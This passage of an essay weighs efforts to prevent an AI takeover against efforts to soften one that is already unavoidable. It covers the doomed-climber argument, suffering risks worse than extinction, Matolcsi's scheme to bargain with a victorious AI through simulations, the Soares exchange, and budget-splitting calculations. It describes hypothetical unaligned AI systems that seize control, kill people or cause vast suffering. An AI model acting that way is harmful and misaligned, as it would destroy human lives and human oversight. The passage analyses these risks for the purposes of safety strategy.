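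Some deaths seem avoidable even if an AI takeover can't be prevented. Greenblatt notes that failed takeover attempts along the way could kill many people, for example through a pandemic, and that measures which don't stop AI in the end could still reduce those deaths. Suppose such measures cut the expected share of people who die in a catastrophe from 50% to 49%. With eight billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives if a catastrophe happens. At the 84% risk of catastrophe used in the earlier worked example, the measures would save about 67 million lives in expectation. The research programme in that example, which cut the risk from 84% to 83%, would save 40 million in expectation if a catastrophe kills half of humanity.

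That comparison counts only deaths. A takeover that killed no one would still leave humans without power and probably make the future much worse. Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what people do. His argument is reasonable if the long-term future dominates the calculation, but weaker for someone who cares mainly about the people alive now.

If a takeover would kill four billion people, postponing it by a year also gives each of them another year of life. The wager leaves out what people lose in the meantime if they give up health, savings or time with their children to work on prevention. They face the same trade-off as a patient considering a treatment that could add 30 years of life but would ruin half of the patient's last good year if it failed. With a 5% chance of success, the treatment adds 1.5 years in expectation and takes away a little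 under half a year, so it is worth having. With a 1% chance, it adds 0.3 years and still takes away about half a year, which is more than it adds.

### The doomed climber

Prevention work can also make an unavoidable catastrophe worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue this in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* by imagining a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her falling. Refusing is kinder, because the chalk would only turn broken bones into a fatal accident.

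One argument against making AI safer has four premises. The first is that a serious safety failure, meaning one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen at some point. The second is that the more powerful AI is at the first such failure, the worse we should expect things to be. The third is that safety measures postpone that failure until AI is more powerful. The fourth is that people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. It follows from these premises that people shouldn't make AI safer.

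The paper presents this as a puzzle and considers three kinds of reply. An optimist may say that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. The paper answers that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, much as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, chance would sometimes put danger ahead, and the later this happened, the worse it would be.

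Another reply is that people can still reduce the harm a catastrophe does. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary mitigation, such as antivirals against a virus that an AI is about to release, but doubt that it could do much against a final catastrophe. They add that mitigation may make the date of failure less predictable, which is bad if damage grows at an increasing rate. In an invented example where damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm. An even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 has the same average date but an expected harm of 125 units. Mitigation can still reduce expected harm despite this effect. If it also halved the harm at every date, the expected harm would be 62.5 units, below the original 100.

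The third kind of reply concerns what happens after the first failure. A climber who breaks an ankle may learn to climb better, and people might similarly recover from a partial loss of control over AI with a clearer idea of what went wrong. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their argument applies again to each later climb. That seems hasty, because a climber who has learned something is no longer certain to fall. Their better answer is that companies and regulators may apply the lesson too slowly to keep up with the technology.

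Another reply in this family is for people who believe the point of no return has passed. Suppose a terrorist will attack a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. The first successful attack will then be the larger one on the town, but saving the village obviously makes the world better. Likewise, if an AI catastrophe is coming anyway, people can still prevent smaller disasters before it. Cappelen and colleagues agree that the case is complicated. Nobody can be sure a catastrophe is coming, they point out, since a very powerful AI might ignore us. They add that preventing small disasters might make AI look safe, attract investment and bring the catastrophe forward.

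In a footnote, they reject a reply very close to the wager, that safety work is rational even if it is extremely unlikely to succeed, as long as it might avert an existential catastrophe. They think the potential damage will probably outweigh the expected benefit. Whether it does depends on the chance of success and on how large the benefit and the damage are. Suppose reaching the top is worth 100 units, the climber can reach it only with chalk, and chalk makes a fall 10 units worse. With a 20% chance of reaching the top, chalk is worth 20 − 8 = 12 units. With a 5% chance, it is worth 5 − 9.5 = −4.5 units. Chalk does more good than harm only if the chance is above one in eleven, or about 9%.

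The paper gives people who think success is very unlikely a reason to examine closely what their work would lead to if it fails. It gives less guidance to someone who thinks the first serious failure would kill everyone. The authors note that once a climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, climbing higher makes the fall no worse. But they doubt that the harm from AI has such a limit, because an AI that could kill everyone could also enslave and torture them.

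### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some catastrophes that can no longer be prevented may be much worse than others. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses "s-risk" (suffering risk) for events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that these risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability.

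An AI could cause such suffering without being cruel. Gloor (2016) suggests in *Suffering-focused AI safety* that an uncontrolled AI might create vast numbers of worker programs, or detailed simulations of evolution, and that some of these might be able to suffer. An AI with no preference against suffering would create them for even the slightest advantage. An AI with a modest goal might be worse in this respect than one whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips. The paperclip maker would use its resources for paperclips, while an AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip could use nearly all of its resources for defence and research.

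Gloor proposes "fail-safe" measures to reduce the suffering an AI would cause if control fails, arguing that avoiding the worst outcomes may be much easier than getting everything right. Designers could give an AI a simpler backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain checks. Researchers who don't expect their system to become powerful could test it on a goal that is easy to program, interesting to study and fairly harmless if the system does become powerful. Safety researchers could also concentrate on the kinds of AI whose failures would be worst.

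These are early ideas with obvious difficulties. People with different values would have to agree on the checks, the backup goal would have to take over at the right moment, and developers who aren't worried about safety would need a reason to adopt these measures. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, which builds on Gloor's proposals, describes such efforts as mostly theoretical so far.

The idea still matters for the wager because of what Gloor calls near misses, in which an AI has almost the right goals. Such an AI may be more dangerous than one that is indifferent to us. For example, it might aim to fill the universe with humanlike beings but be wrong about what is good for them. Suppose survival is worth 100, extinction is worth 0 and a near miss is worth −1,000. A plan that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point gains 1 unit of expected value. If it also shifts a tenth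 of a percentage point of probability from extinction to near misses, it loses 1 unit, which cancels the gain. Alignment research that brings a system most of the way to good goals could have this effect, and a researcher who ignored the lost cases would not look for it.

### Bargaining with an AI that has already won

An AI that has taken over might still spare people if it expected to gain by doing so. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, describes how humans could arrange this. In possible worlds where humanity solves alignment and spreads through the universe, our descendants could run many simulations of societies on the verge of building powerful AI, and make them convincing enough to fool a newly built AI. If an AI takes over in a simulation, leaves people in peace and rewrites its own code so that it will never harm them, our descendants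 give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, it gets at most a server to run on.

A new AI that takes over in the real world can't tell whether it is in such a simulation. An AI that wants as many planets as possible would lose one by sparing the Earth if its world is real, and gain ten if its world is simulated. It should therefore spare the Earth if it thinks the chance of being in a simulation is above one in eleven. It has to commit to this early, before it becomes clever enough to find out which kind of world it is in.

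Sparing people might also delay the AI's expansion into space, which would lose it far more than one planet. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the resources within reach, and thinks our descendants could give the AI more than that in return. He admits that people in lucky worlds would simply be giving up resources to save people in unlucky ones.

MIRI's Nate Soares had criticised earlier proposals of this kind and replied in the comments. He thought the simulations added nothing, and that what mattered was whether surviving humans would have enough to offer. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history keeps splitting into branches. Someone can put humanity's chance of survival at 20% because they don't know how hard the problem is, even though nearly all branches from here end the same way. If survival would take 75 lucky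 quantum coin flips, only about one branch in 4 × 10²² survives. Even if people there spent everything they had, they could not buy one star for humans in the other branches. Soares also expected them to prefer other uses for their resources, and thought aliens with stranger purposes might outbid them.

Matolcsi replied that the world is too chaotic for the odds to be so extreme, and that the helpers could also come from branches that split off long ago and had better luck. Soares objected that such distant helpers would have far too many doomed civilisations to save, and couldn't tell the ones that existed from merely imaginable ones. When the two then tried to draw up a bet, Soares conceded that this last argument was wrong, and that the share of aliens who would honour such a deal was not vanishingly small. He still expected any future that people were sold into to be weird rather than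 nice.

Other readers doubted that the promise would be kept, just as an adult is free to ignore a childhood vow to spend a future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of it. Another reader pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations of its own to reassure its younger self. On this view, simulations can't improve on ordinary bargaining, in which the weaker side gets a share roughly in proportion to its chance of winning. Greenblatt thought that even a tiny share would probably be enough, since keeping people alive takes so few resources.

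The scheme has only a slim chance of working. An AI might not take simulations seriously, and Matolcsi accepts that an AI in a hurry might still kill billions of people during the takeover. But pursuing the scheme takes almost nothing away from prevention, because humans would give the promised reward later, and only in worlds where they had succeeded. Prevention also helps the scheme, since the more likely humans are to solve alignment, the more seriously an AI should take the offer.

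### Malaria nets

Matolcsi also asked why, if the outcome is as settled as Soares's figure implies, anyone should work on AI safety rather than earn money and give it to a charity that distributes malaria nets. Tiny quantum events determine who is conceived, and so whether Soares or a sibling was born. If all such events over 50 years could change humanity's chance of survival by no more than one part in 2⁷⁵, a whole career couldn't change it by more than that either. Greenblatt argued conversely that if Soares's existence had lowered the risk by even one part in ten billion, a single chance event before his birth had changed the odds by vastly more than Soares's figure allows.

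Soares answered that physics can settle an outcome without anyone knowing what it is. He asked whether Matolcsi would give up in a fully deterministic universe because the answer already existed. He also accepted that his choices get their meaning from the worlds in which survival depends on them, which is the central idea of the wager. He said he meant the most extreme odds to apply to people who can already hear the AI's factories approaching, not to people in 2024.

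As Chrysippus observed about doctors, an outcome can be predetermined and still depend on somebody's effort, so determinism alone is no reason to stop trying. Effort is futile only if the outcome would be the same without it. Someone certain that it would be sees no case in which prevention could succeed, and for that person Matolcsi's advice is sound. A 2019 estimate put the cost of saving a child with nets at $3,710. That child gets a full life if the world is safe. If everyone is going to die in ten years, the child still gets about ten years, at $371 a year, while money spent on prevention buys nothing.

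### Dividing a budget

Few people are that certain, so most need a way to divide their effort. Suppose a budget can go to prevention or mitigation, and that there are only winnable and lost cases. If a share x of the budget goes to prevention, it produces 100√x units of value in a winnable case. The rest produces 10√(1 − x) units in a lost case. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so four times the money does twice the good. With w as the probability of the winnable case, the expected value is

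w × 100√x + (1 − w) × 10√(1 − x)

The best split is the one where moving another dollar either way gains nothing. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x / (1 − x) = [10w / (1 − w)]²

| Chance of the winnable case | Best share for prevention | Value of the best split | Value if everything goes to prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 21.5 | 20 |
| 5% | 22% | 10.7 | 5 |
| 1% | 1% | 10.0 | 1 |

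Someone who counts lost cases as zero will choose 100% in every row. This mistake loses only about 7% of the value at 20%, but more than half at 5%.

With square roots, mitigation always gets some of the budget, because the first dollar spent on it does so much good. But the result at 5% doesn't depend on them. If each dollar did as much good as the one before, prevention would be worth 5 units in expectation and mitigation 9.5, so the whole budget should go to mitigation. The example also leaves out winnable cases in which people try to prevent catastrophe and fail. Mitigation would help in those cases too, so its best share is somewhat higher than the table shows.

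Defenders of the wager can reply that the example makes prevention only ten times as valuable as mitigation. Preventing extinction would save everyone alive and everyone who might live later, while mitigation might save some people for a while under an AI's rule. The best share to devote to prevention changes quickly with this ratio.

| Value of prevention relative to mitigation | Winnable case 20% | Winnable case 5% | Winnable case 1% |
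|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 6% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 10 to 1 | 86% | 22% | 1% |
| 100 to 1 | 99.8% | 96.5% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.998% | 99.96% | 99% |

Prevention should get more than half of the budget whenever the ratio is greater than the odds against the winnable case. Those odds are 4 to 1 if the winnable case has a probability of 20%, 19 to 1 at 5% and 99 to 1 at 1%. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, following the wager is very nearly correct at all three probabilities.

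This is a good reply, but the ratio depends on how much each budget would achieve, not only on the value of survival. Suppose survival is worth 10,000 times as much as the best that mitigation could do, and mitigation is sure to work. If the entire prevention budget would raise the chance of survival in the winnable case by only a tenth of a percentage point, the ratio is back to 10 to 1. The ratio also falls if some outcomes are far worse than extinction and mitigation could avert them. And if defenders reach a high ratio by counting vast numbers of future people, their argument becomes subject to the dispute over how much weight to give small chances of enormous payoffs.

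A defender who argues from the ratio also no longer treats lost cases as worth nothing. They weigh every case by its probability and by what people could do in it, as Vaniver recommends, and conclude that prevention is usually the better choice. That may well be true, but it leaves some room for spending on mitigation. With a 5% chance of the winnable case and a ratio of 100 to 1, mitigation should get 3.5% of the money, or $35 million out of every billion.
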